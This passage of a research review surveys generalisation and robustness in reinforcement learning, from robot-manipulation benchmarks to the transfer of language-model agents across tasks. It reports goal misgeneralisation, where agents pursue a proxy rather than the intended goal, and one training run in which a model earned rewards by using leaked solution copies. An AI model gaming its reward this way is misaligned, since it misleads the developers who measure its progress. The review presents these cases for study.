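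STAR-Gen, the taxonomy in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025), instead classifies changes by whether they affect the image, the instruction or the correct behaviour. For a robot that has to put a carrot on a plate, a new tablecloth changes only the image, a heavier carrot that looks the same changes only the correct behaviour, and a carrot in a new place changes both. The robot can ignore the new tablecloth, but it has to act differently in the other two cases.

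Changes that an agent should ignore can still affect it. In *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) changed the appearance of a simple game while holding its state fixed. The agent's internal representation of the image shifted, mostly along about ten directions in which it had already varied during training. Adding noise along the main directions during training improved agents' performance with unfamiliar visuals.

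Test contexts can also lie inside or outside the training range. If an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1.1, a test at 0.8 requires interpolation and a test at 0.3 requires extrapolation. The distinction is less clear with several parameters, because a test can be inside every range but far from most of what the agent has practised. For example, if training samples mass, friction and motor strength independently and uniformly, only one episode in 1,000 combines the heaviest tenth of bodies with the most slippery tenth of floors and the weakest tenth of motors.

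### The early protocols

Packer and colleagues built three versions of each of six simulated control tasks. The first has fixed physics. The second draws each parameter from a range around its usual value, and the third draws from outside that range. For a two-link pendulum, for example, the length is 1 in the first version, 0.75 to 1.25 in the second, and either 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 in the third. The interpolation score comes from training and testing on the second version. The extrapolation score is a geometric mean over three harder pairings, such as training on the second version and testing on the third. These are average success rates in per cent for agents with ordinary feed-forward networks:

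| Algorithm | Fixed physics | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| PPO with EPOpt | 85 | 85 | 59 |

EPOpt is a training method that, after a warm-up, updates the policy only on the worst 10% of sampled episodes. It helped PPO but stopped A2C from learning most of the tasks. Scores also differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. PPO's three scores on the hopper were 86, 40 and 10, while A2C still scored 94 on extrapolation with the cart and pole.

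The size of these drops depends partly on the benchmark's design. Packer and colleagues picked the ranges by hand so that a PPO agent trained on fixed physics would struggle at the corners of the second version and fail completely at the far corners of the third. The comparison between algorithms is therefore more informative than the size of the drop.

*Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested whether training return predicts robustness. It trained seven variants of PPO on five Gym tasks, then added noise or changed properties such as mass, friction and wind. In 18 of 20 combinations of task and disturbance, variants with higher training returns tended to be less robust. Several of these correlations are weak and only seven variants were tested, but the results don't support choosing an algorithm by its training return. Networks with 16 units per layer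 were often more robust than networks with 64.

Network size had the opposite effect on Procgen. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained on 500 levels of each of 16 games did better on unseen levels when their networks had about 4 or 16 times as many parameters. The two results may be compatible, because the Gym agents mostly trained with one fixed set of physics, so a larger network could improve mainly by fitting that set more closely. The Procgen agents trained on hundreds of levels, which favors learning what the levels have in common. Testing this explanation would require varying the network size and the number of training contexts together.

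"Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning", which introduced Procgen, varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000 and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 to close the generalisation gap. In another experiment, agents trained on levels in a fixed order, returning to the first after each failure. They became competent at the first several levels, which looked like progress, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

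A Procgen seed changes the layout, the artwork and the enemies at once, so a low test score doesn't show which change caused it. Kirk and colleagues recommend combining procedural generation with factors that researchers can set individually.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains an agent in many versions of a simulator, in the hope that the real world will be like one more version. At the start of each episode, a program draws new values for properties such as friction or lighting. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) traces its use in robotics to a 2017 object detector. The detector was trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lights and camera positions, yet could locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. Researchers later randomised mass, friction and delays, and trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube by widening the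 randomisation ranges as the policy improved. Randomisation wasn't always enough, and for one four-legged robot, researchers first had to make a better model of the motors.

A wider range covers more of what the agent might meet, but it doesn't reliably produce a more robust agent. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, trained PPO, SAC and the model-based TD-MPC2 on 18 Control Suite tasks. They used either fixed physics or one of four ranges for mass, damping, motor strength, friction and the length of body parts. These are the ranges for mass, where 1 is the usual value:

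| Setting | Mass |
|---|---|
| Narrow training | 0.85 to 1.15 |
| Moderate training | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| Broad training | 0.70 to 1.30 |
| Extensive training | 0.50 to 1.80 |
| Test near the usual values | 0.85 to 1.15 |
| Shifted test | 0.70 to 0.85 or 1.15 to 1.30 |

Each test used 15 fixed environments. All three algorithms could benefit from randomisation, and none benefited consistently more than the others. Broad and extensive training covered every value in the shifted test but didn't consistently beat narrow or moderate training. On a task where a finger spins an object, narrow training did well in the shifted test even though it covered none of the test values. Hamed and colleagues suggest that more variety makes the task harder to learn and leaves less practice in each condition. The same trade-off appeared with successive task sets in Banyan.

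The study used a standard configuration for each algorithm, so it can't show whether larger networks would cope with wider ranges, which would be a real benefit of scale. Its transfer scores also come from the best of several training runs, so they show what a method can achieve but not how often it produces a fragile agent. Such omissions are common. Of 185 claims about transfer that He and Xu graded, only 15 both isolated the cause of the benefit and reported how much results varied.

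### Robot tests that change one thing at a time

The most detailed recent tests come from robot manipulation. Most of the policies tested learned by copying demonstrations rather than by trial and error, but the same tests would work for any policy.

In *THE COLOSSEUM*, Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024) defined 14 variations of 20 simulated tasks, including changes to object colour and size, lighting, camera position and friction. They trained four policies on unchanged scenes, with 100 demonstrations per task, and also tested a system that needed no training. Single changes typically reduced success by 30 to 50%, and all the changes together reduced it by at least 75%. Each result comes from a single training seed. In a smaller experiment with a real robot arm, new object colours reduced success by 83%, while new sizes slightly raised it. Simulated and real results agreed moderately well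 across the changes (R² = 0.61).

One of their experiments separates the effect of unfamiliar conditions from that of harder tasks. A policy called PerAct succeeded in 34.5% of attempts in unchanged scenes and 6.4% with everything changed. When the researchers trained it with all the changes present, the second figure rose to 27.5%. About three quarters of the drop therefore came from unfamiliar conditions. The rest was presumably because the changed tasks were harder to do or to learn.

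Several newer benchmarks modify LIBERO, a simulated suite on which good models succeed in well over 90% of attempts. They test vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven factors and found that the camera position and the arm's starting pose mattered most. π0's success rate fell from 94% to 16% when they moved the camera and to 7% when they changed the starting pose, but only to 80% when they changed the lighting.

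Newer models do much better. *RoboSeed* (2026) and *E0.5* (2026) report results for models that trained only on standard LIBERO scenes. The table compares these with a 2025 model, OpenVLA-OFT, before and after Fei and colleagues trained it on more than 20,000 demonstrations in varied scenes. It gives success rates in per cent:

| Model | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | All seven factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
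| OpenVLA-OFT | 56 | 22 | 93 | 68 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with varied training | 93 | 30 | 95 | 80 |
| Model in *RoboSeed* | 66 | 61 | 95 | 80 |
| E0.5 | 84 | 84 | 99 | 89 |

Varied training nearly solved the camera problem but helped little with the starting pose. The standard benchmark would have shown none of the later improvement, because this version of OpenVLA-OFT already scored 97.6% on unchanged LIBERO tasks, slightly more than the 96.75% of the model in *RoboSeed*.

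Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, left the tasks alone and changed the robot's hardware and set-up. They varied 11 properties, including the camera mounts, the strength and timing of movements, and wear on the gripper, each at five levels. They also checked that some model or controller could solve every condition. These are the average success rates for eight models:

| Level of change | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
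|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 93% | 91% | 85% | 77% | 59% | 51% |

Robustness to one kind of change didn't carry over to others. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on the LIBERO-Plus changes succeeded more often than the ordinary version when the camera was moved (79% against 59%) or tilted (87% against 70%). When the robot's commands were rotated, which doesn't alter the image directly, the two versions did about equally well (66% and 67%).

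The form of a policy's commands can affect its robustness. X-VLA tells the arm which position to reach instead of how far to move, so it can keep correcting an error. Its success rate fell by less than one percentage point when its commands were rotated, but it fell to 30% when the camera was moved, a difference that a single robustness score would hide.

STAR-Gen's tests also cover instructions and real robots. In more than 1,600 trials, Gao and colleagues found that open-source models often performed poorly when only the meaning of the instruction changed, for example when it described an object by its colour instead of naming it. Pretraining on large amounts of text had not solved this problem.

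### When several things change together

If two changes act independently, each should remove the same share of successes whether or not the other is present. Let s₀ be the success rate with no change, s_A and s_B the rates with one change each, and s_AB the rate with both. Independence then means

s_AB = s_A × s_B / s₀

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of attempts under normal conditions, 60% with a moved camera and 75% with dim lighting. If the two changes affect success independently, it should succeed in 50% of attempts with both. If it succeeds in only 40%, each change does more harm when the other is present.

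Fei and colleagues tested pairs of six changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each. They used a statistic that is negative exactly when s_AB is below this prediction, and it was consistently negative. Tests that change one factor at a time would therefore overestimate how well this model works when several factors change, as they usually do outside a laboratory. The result may not hold for other models.

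A large drop in success under combined changes doesn't by itself show that the changes interact. Fourteen independent changes that each removed 11% of successes would together remove about 80%, which is close to PerAct's loss when Pumacay and colleagues applied all their changes at once. To tell whether the changes interact, researchers need the same policy's results under each change alone.

### Measuring robustness

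Plotting score against the size of the shift shows more than a single test, because two agents can do equally well after a small shift and very differently after a large one. The size should be a physical quantity, such as degrees of camera rotation. Fei and colleagues instead sorted their tasks into five difficulty levels by how well four models did on them, so those models' scores fall from level to level largely because of how the levels were defined.

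Larger changes don't always make a task harder. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested a version of GR00T-N1.7 at three levels of each type of change. Its success rate fell from 63% to 46% and then 29% as the camera moved further, but rose from 72% to 78.5% and then 81.5% as the level of distracting objects increased.

The area under the curve summarises it in one number. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* multiplies the return at each shift size by the step between sizes and adds the results. This is useful when nobody knows how large the shift will be in practice, but the number depends on the largest shift tested. In LIBERO-RIG, for example, the average success rate is 84% over the first three levels and 73% over all five.

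Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. Suppose one agent scores 80% in each of ten contexts, while another scores 95% in eight and 20% in two. Both average 80%, but over the worst fifth of contexts the first averages 80% and the second 20%. EPOpt trains policies to raise this tail average, known as the conditional value at risk. He and Xu note that such caution helps when conditions are unknown and failures have serious consequences, but otherwise reduces performance unnecessarily.

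Estimating tail scores takes more data than estimating averages. If an agent's true success rate is 80% in all ten contexts and researchers run 25 episodes in each, the lowest measured rate will be about 68% on average, just by chance. Researchers can avoid this bias by using one set of episodes to find the worst contexts and a fresh set to score them.

Another measure compares an agent's score under shift with the score that its unshifted performance would predict. Researchers fit a line through the results of many agents and see how far each agent lies above or below it. A straight line through the eight models that Cui and colleagues compared gives these predictions, with shifted success averaged over all the hardware changes:

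| Model | Unshifted success | Predicted shifted success | Actual shifted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97% | 79% | 85% |
| π0 | 92% | 71% | 75% |
| X-VLA | 98% | 80% | 71% |

X-VLA has the highest unshifted score of the eight models, but its shifted score is 9 points below what the fitted line predicts. π0 has a lower unshifted score and does better than predicted. The line is only a rough estimate because it is based on eight models, two of them much weaker than the rest.

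In a scaling study, researchers can use this measure to test whether a larger model is more robust than its better performance under ordinary conditions would suggest. They can't determine this from the robot benchmarks, because the models compared there differ in architecture and training data as well as size.

### How the gap can grow while robustness improves

Suppose researchers twice increase training compute tenfold and measure how often the agent fails. The numbers are invented:

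| Relative compute | Failures in training conditions | Failures under shift | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| 10 | 20% | 48% | 28 points |
| 100 | 10% | 38% | 28 points |

The agent improves in both conditions, and its success rate under shift rises from 40% to 62%, but the gap grows from 20 to 28 points. Someone who looked only at the gap would conclude that scale had made the agent less robust. If the trends continued for another tenfold increase, the failure rates would be 5% without shift and about 30% with it, and the gap would shrink to 25 points. The gap can therefore grow and then shrink while both failure rates fall steadily.

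The training results alone would be misleading in the other direction. Each tenfold increase in compute halves the failure rate in training conditions but reduces it by only a fifth under shift, which corresponds to power-law exponents of about −0.30 and −0.10. Two tenfold increases reduced the training failure rate from 40% to 10%. Reducing the shifted rate from 38% to 10% would take about six more, or a million times as much compute. A study should therefore report both failure rates at every scale and fit a separate trend to each.

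### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent that does badly under shift may have lost its skill, or it may be using that skill to pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a Procgen game in which an agent runs and jumps to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

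Only the coin earned a reward in both cases. But on every training level, collecting the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned identical rewards, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal. Putting the coin in a random place on as few as 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Variety in training therefore helps most when it separates the intended goal from the alternatives, which even a million extra levels with the coin at the end wouldn't do.

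A score can miss the problem because it counts only successes. Suppose two agents play 100 levels with the coin in random places:

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Collects the coin | 60 | 60 |
| Dies on the way | 40 | 5 |
| Reaches the end without the coin | 0 | 35 |

Both agents score 60%. Agent A needs more skill, which further training might provide. Agent B is already skilful but has learned to run to the end of the level, and further training on the usual levels might only make it better at that. Some of B's successes may also be accidents, because a coin often lies on the way. This problem can't be detected from scores on the usual levels, because the ratio of failures to successes that Hilton and colleagues extrapolated for CoinRun would fall just as smoothly for an agent that had learned to run to the end.

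In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it and kept losing reward, doing worse than if it had stood still.

Fei and colleagues found similar behaviour in robot models, which seemed robust to reworded instructions largely because they ignored the instructions. Rewording caused the second-smallest average drop in success of the seven changes tested. But when the researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success on one group of LIBERO tasks hardly changed. When they asked models to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero. Recordings showed that the models tended to carry out the original task rather than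 try and fail to grasp the new object.

To detect goal misgeneralisation, researchers have to put the intended goal and its likely substitutes in different places and record which one the agent reaches. They also need to guess the substitutes in advance, which is easy when the goal is a coin at the end of a level and much harder for a household robot. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the problem by choosing training levels according to regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own. An agent that runs past the coin has high regret on levels where the coin is elsewhere, so a method that favours high-regret levels will train it on more of them, even if they are rare. In grid worlds, such methods were more resistant to goal misgeneralisation than ordinary domain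 randomisation, though they didn't always prevent it.

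## Whether language-model agents escape the problem

Most of the agents described so far started as random networks and learned only from the tasks in their suite. A language model, by contrast, first learns to predict text from a huge and varied collection, a stage called pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks such as solving mathematics problems, repairing code or using software tools. If pretraining supplies the variety that control suites lack, training on narrow tasks may not limit these agents to those tasks.

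### The argument from pretraining

A half-cheetah agent has only ever controlled the cheetah, so it has no other experience to draw on when conditions change. A language model has already been trained on text that includes algebra, computer programs, shopping pages and household instructions. According to the argument, the model has learned useful methods from this text, and reinforcement learning only has to make it more likely to use the ones that work. Some of those methods, such as checking an answer or splitting a problem into parts, are useful almost everywhere, so practice in mathematics should also help with code or planning.

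The amount of computation used in the two stages fits this account, at least for early reasoning models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computation used for pretraining. So small a final stage seems more likely to adjust existing abilities than to build new ones. Reinforcement learning's share may have grown since, because the paper also reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computation on it for o3 as for o1.

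The argument could also be only partly right. Pretraining could supply many skills, but practice in one domain might not improve how a model uses them in another, or might even damage skills that go unused. A model could have every skill a task requires and still fail to combine them.

### Fitting a curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out how performance grows during reinforcement learning. Their models mostly solved mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The score was the pass rate, the share of attempts that end in a correct answer. A pass rate can't exceed 1, so they fitted a curve that levels off:

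R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the training compute, R₀ is the initial pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

As an invented example, suppose R₀ = 0.25, A = 0.65, B = 1 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours. The pass rate is 45% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 61% after 20,000 and 65% after 200,000. The first tenfold increase adds about 16 percentage points, and the second adds only about 3.

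In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters, fitted their curve to results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued training to 100,000. The curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645 for the pass rate, which levelled off at about 0.65. A power law fitted to the same results predicted a ceiling of 1.0. Starting both fits at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74 and left their curve's at 0.645. For a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, they fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and followed the run to 45,000. These forecasts extend to two or three times the GPU-hours used in the fit, far short of the hundredfold forecasts that Zheng and colleagues made for Starpilot and Craftax.

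The ceiling depends on how the developers train the model. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while three runs of a single recipe stayed within about 0.015 of their average. Some methods that performed best with little computation had lower ceilings. The starting model also mattered. Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the computation for reinforcement learning, as expected from the argument about pretraining.

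The curve describes a fairly narrow kind of success, however. The validation set was 1,000 problems drawn at random from the same collection of 53,000 that supplied the training problems. The model had not trained on them, but they were no more unfamiliar than a new level of a Procgen game. Khatri and colleagues chose this test because it follows standard practice in pretraining research, and they leave open how well the gains carry over to other tests. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, also rose steadily in their long runs. But in runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while the validation score kept rising, so the fitted curve alone would not have shown the stall.

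Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested similar forecasts on benchmarks outside the training distribution. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, and a second copy on mathematics and code. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued to step 350, using nearly twice the computation. The curve with a ceiling and a straight line against the logarithm of computation both fitted the early results almost perfectly. Later, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off. They therefore couldn't judge from a good fit to the early results whether a ceiling was near.

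Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all benchmarks, but much less reliable for individual coding and planning benchmarks. As with the pooled fits on the control suites, an average can be predictable even when the individual scores are not.

### Training in one domain and testing in another

Cheng and colleagues also trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems as Qwen. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other benchmarks, covering coding, knowledge, planning and general abilities, one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but didn't help on every benchmark.

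Since the training problems were identical, the different results must come largely from the starting models. This supports the argument's claim that pretraining plays a large role, but not its prediction that practice in mathematics helps generally. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the Gemma model had already been trained to follow instructions, while the Qwen model was a base model without that training.

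Interactive tasks allow a stricter test, because the rules and the available actions change as well as the subject. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents in one of five text-based environments and tested them in all five. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and in SearchQA the agent answers questions with a search engine. TextCraft involves crafting items from Minecraft, ALFWorld involves household chores, and BabyAI is a grid world. These are the scores out of 100 for a model with 7 billion parameters:

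| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, training raised the score by 41 points in the environment where the agent practised and by 3.4 points in the others. The score fell in 5 of the 20 pairings of a training environment with a different test environment.

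The exceptions show what agents carry over from one environment to another. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points, more than it raised the score on SearchQA itself. Before training, the agent tended to paste a whole instruction into the shop's search box, but it learned to search for the important details. Training on BabyAI reduced the WebShop score by nearly two-thirds. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that agents came to rely on this list, which WebShop doesn't provide.

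A smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, gained an average of 3.3 points in unfamiliar environments, almost the same as the larger one. Before this training, the larger model already averaged 37 points across the five environments, and the smaller one averaged 26. This 11-point difference is more than three times the average gain that training in one environment produced in the others. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the results suggest that the ability to perform across environments came from the starting model and that reinforcement learning added little to it.

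Agents could learn to handle a wider range of tasks by training in more environments. When Xi and colleagues trained the WebShop agent further on TextCraft, it scored 82.5 on TextCraft and still scored 86.3 on WebShop. Training in all five environments, one after another or together, also worked well. But these agents did well in environments they had trained in, so the results don't show that they could handle one they hadn't trained in.

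The choice of training environment may also affect transfer. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) identifies two properties of training environments that help agents do well in unseen ones: how much information the environment gives about its state, and how much planning it requires.

### New tools and mixed tasks

Transfer looks stronger when the new environment uses a familiar interface. Gupta, Vajreshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context*, trained small models to use tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside software. Each server offers a set of tools, such as Wikipedia search or unit conversion. The agent chooses a server, reads the descriptions of its tools and calls the ones it needs. Training used 304 tasks on 28 servers, and one of the tests added 11 servers that the agents had never used. Another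 language model scored how fully the agent completed each task, from 0 to 10:

| Model | Familiar servers, before | Familiar servers, after | Test with new servers, before | Test with new servers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 2.73 | 3.87 | 3.16 | 4.12 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 2.33 | 3.18 | 2.82 | 3.46 |

On new servers, the first model gained 84% as much as it did on familiar ones, and the second gained 75% as much. Most tasks on the new servers were of medium difficulty, while all those on familiar servers were hard, so the higher scores on the new servers don't show that the agents were better with unfamiliar tools.

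These percentages may overstate the transfer. Gupta and colleagues describe the test in one place as using only the 11 new servers and in another as also using the 28 familiar ones. The new servers also follow the same protocol as the familiar ones, so an agent can reuse its whole procedure for finding and calling tools. That ability is useful, but it is closer to handling a new case of a known type than to entering a new domain.

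The reward affected transfer too. The results in the table come from training in which a model judged the agent against a checklist written for each task. When the same kind of model gave one overall score instead, the 4-billion-parameter agent still improved on familiar servers but not on the test with new ones.

Training on several kinds of task at once can help with each of them. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on code repair, terminal tasks and office tasks. The model's score on an office benchmark peaked at 80.3%, compared with 76.5% for a model trained on the same number of office tasks and nothing else. Training on code and terminal tasks therefore seems to have helped with office work, although the mixed run also involved more training in total.

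They then continued training with more tasks and a fourth kind, in which the agent adds a whole feature to a program. Over both stages, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 43.6 to 60.1. All five match kinds of task in the training mixture, but the score rose by 52.6 points on one office benchmark and only 1.2 on code repair.

In the first stage, the model practised repairing code but had not yet trained on feature development, so feature development serves as a held-out test. The practice didn't clearly help, even though the two tasks are closely related. The share of features the model fully completed rose from 3% to 6%, but the share of individual software tests its code passed fell from 37.9% to 28.6%. After training on feature development, the model passed 39.9% of the tests and still completed 6% of the features.

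Rewards can also rise for reasons other than skill. In one early run, 43% of the rewarded attempts at feature development used copies of the solution that were accidentally available in the environment. A scaling curve fitted to that run would partly have measured how well the model found these copies, which the team later removed.

### New methods or better choices

One way to test whether reinforcement learning only sharpens a model is to allow many attempts at each problem. Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so even a problem it rarely solves will probably count as solved when N is large enough.

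Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and a model solves one 50% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Its Pass@1 is 25.5% and its Pass@1,024 is almost 100%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 has risen to 45%, but Pass@1,024 has fallen to 50% because the model can now solve only one of the two problems.

Cheng and colleagues often found this pattern, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task where the original Qwen model rarely succeeded, training on mathematics raised Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and Pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. The effect also depended on the training mixture. On a set of programming contests, Qwen's Pass@1,024 moved in one direction after training on mathematics alone and in the opposite direction after training on mathematics with code.

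They then had Qwen attempt 240 problems 16 times each, both before and after training on mathematics. Another language model grouped the attempts by strategy. The average number of strategies per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's attempts used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts at the same problem. On one programming problem, the original model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the trained model used binary search in 11 of its 16 attempts.

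Sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether these strategies are new. If the original model used a strategy in 5% of attempts, there would be a 44% chance of not seeing it in 16. A much larger sample from the original model would help distinguish absent strategies from rare ones.

Cheng and colleagues also worked out mathematically how selection alone could produce both gains and losses. In their simplified model, an agent first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. Let S be the strategies that training favours most for a new problem, M the strategies that work on it, and P₀ the original model's probabilities. After training, the chance of picking a strategy that works is

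P₀(S and M)/P₀(S)

Suppose a model picks strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only C works on a new planning problem. If training on mathematics rewards A and C equally and eliminates B, the chance of picking C rises to 20/70, or 29%. If it rewards A and B and eliminates C, that chance falls to zero. Training on mathematics can therefore improve planning or harm it, depending on whether the strategies it rewards also work for planning.

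The derivation shows that selection alone can produce the mixed results. It can't show that reinforcement learning never adds a strategy, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies.

### Whether models learn to combine skills

A model could have all the skills a task requires and still need training to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* tested this with operations on data structures, such as inserting a number into a list. One set of models trained on single operations and another on sequences of them. Both sets trained for the same number of steps on problems of length 5 to 10 and were tested on problems of length up to 30.

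Models that practised single operations got better at those but often improved little on sequences, while models that practised sequences improved on both. The difference was largest when a task split into branches whose results the model later had to merge. Every model was almost perfect at single operations, but the models that had practised only those soon fell to nearly zero on the full task as problems got longer. Accumulated errors probably don't explain such a low score, since a model that gets 99% of operations right should complete even 60 independent ones about 55% of the time.

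The comparison somewhat favours the models trained on sequences, because each sequence contains several operations, so those models got more practice in the same number of training steps. But this difference can't explain the failures on branching tasks, where the models had already nearly mastered the single operations. Training on sequences gave only modest gains on tasks that needed a new skill, such as working with points in several dimensions.

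*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a case where practising combinations wasn't enough either. Models practised chains of three to five algebra problems by reinforcement learning, with each answer feeding into the next problem. Beforehand, some had studied worked examples that included two-problem chains, while others had studied only the separate kinds of problem. Only the first group improved, even though the second had the separate skills. This conflicts with a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach models to nest functions that transform text.

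How often a model succeeds before reinforcement learning begins may explain the conflict. The algorithms in these studies typically compare several attempts at the same problem, and Khatri and colleagues note that a problem contributes nothing to learning if every attempt gets the same reward. A model that completes a chain once in 10,000 tries has only a 0.16% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, so it will almost never have a success to learn from. A few worked examples could raise the starting rate enough for learning to begin. To test this, researchers could vary the number of worked examples and record the success rate before reinforcement learning starts.

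If this explanation is right, pretraining affects composition through more than the individual skills it teaches. It must also include enough combinations of skills for the model to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning can then make those successes common.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 with the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

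The March scores are evidence against the simplest form of the argument from pretraining. Frontier models could do almost nothing in these environments, despite having been trained on enormous amounts of text and with reinforcement learning. The November scores are equally evidence against the idea that language-model agents can't learn unfamiliar rules through interaction. Within eight months, developers had overcome whatever held the earlier models back.

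It's less clear how unfamiliar the environments still were by then. Once the benchmark was public, developers knew what kind of puzzle it contained and could have trained models on similar ones. An agent trained this way would still face new puzzles, but in a familiar domain, as Procgen agents do on unseen levels. The scores alone don't show whether developers did such training.

The same model scores almost 30 points higher with the adapted setup than with the standard one. A test setup is the software that connects a model to an environment, and it can determine how the model sees the puzzle, what it can remember from earlier turns and how it sends its actions. The 100% score therefore reflects the model and its setup together. The adapted setup may have removed an obstacle that had nothing to do with solving puzzles, in which case the standard score understates the model's ability. It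 may also have done some of the work that an agent in an unfamiliar environment would have to do for itself.

The setup can matter more than the choice of model. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). That is about 9 points above GPT-6.2 Astra on the same setup, but 21 points below Astra on the adapted setup, which is already saturated. A scaling curve that mixed the two setups would be as misleading as one that mixed Meta-World's two sets of rewards.

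These results can't separate the effects of pretraining, reinforcement learning and test setup, because the March and November models may differ in both kinds of training, and the only controlled comparison is between setups. To separate them, researchers would need to apply both the older and the newer reinforcement learning to an older and a newer pretrained model, then test all four combinations in both setups.

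Even those eight scores might not show how much each change contributed. Suppose the older model with the older reinforcement learning scores 1%. Newer pretraining alone raises the score to 10%, newer reinforcement learning alone raises it to 15%, and the two together raise it to 70%. Of the 69-point improvement, 9 points come from pretraining alone, 14 come from reinforcement learning alone, and the other 46 appear only when a model has both.

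## How a suite for scaling studies could be built

Researchers could avoid the ambiguity of the ARC-AGI-3 scores by training agents with every combination of model size, computing budget and training variety, and giving them all the same tests. No existing suite supports the whole plan, but researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

### Training sets that grow

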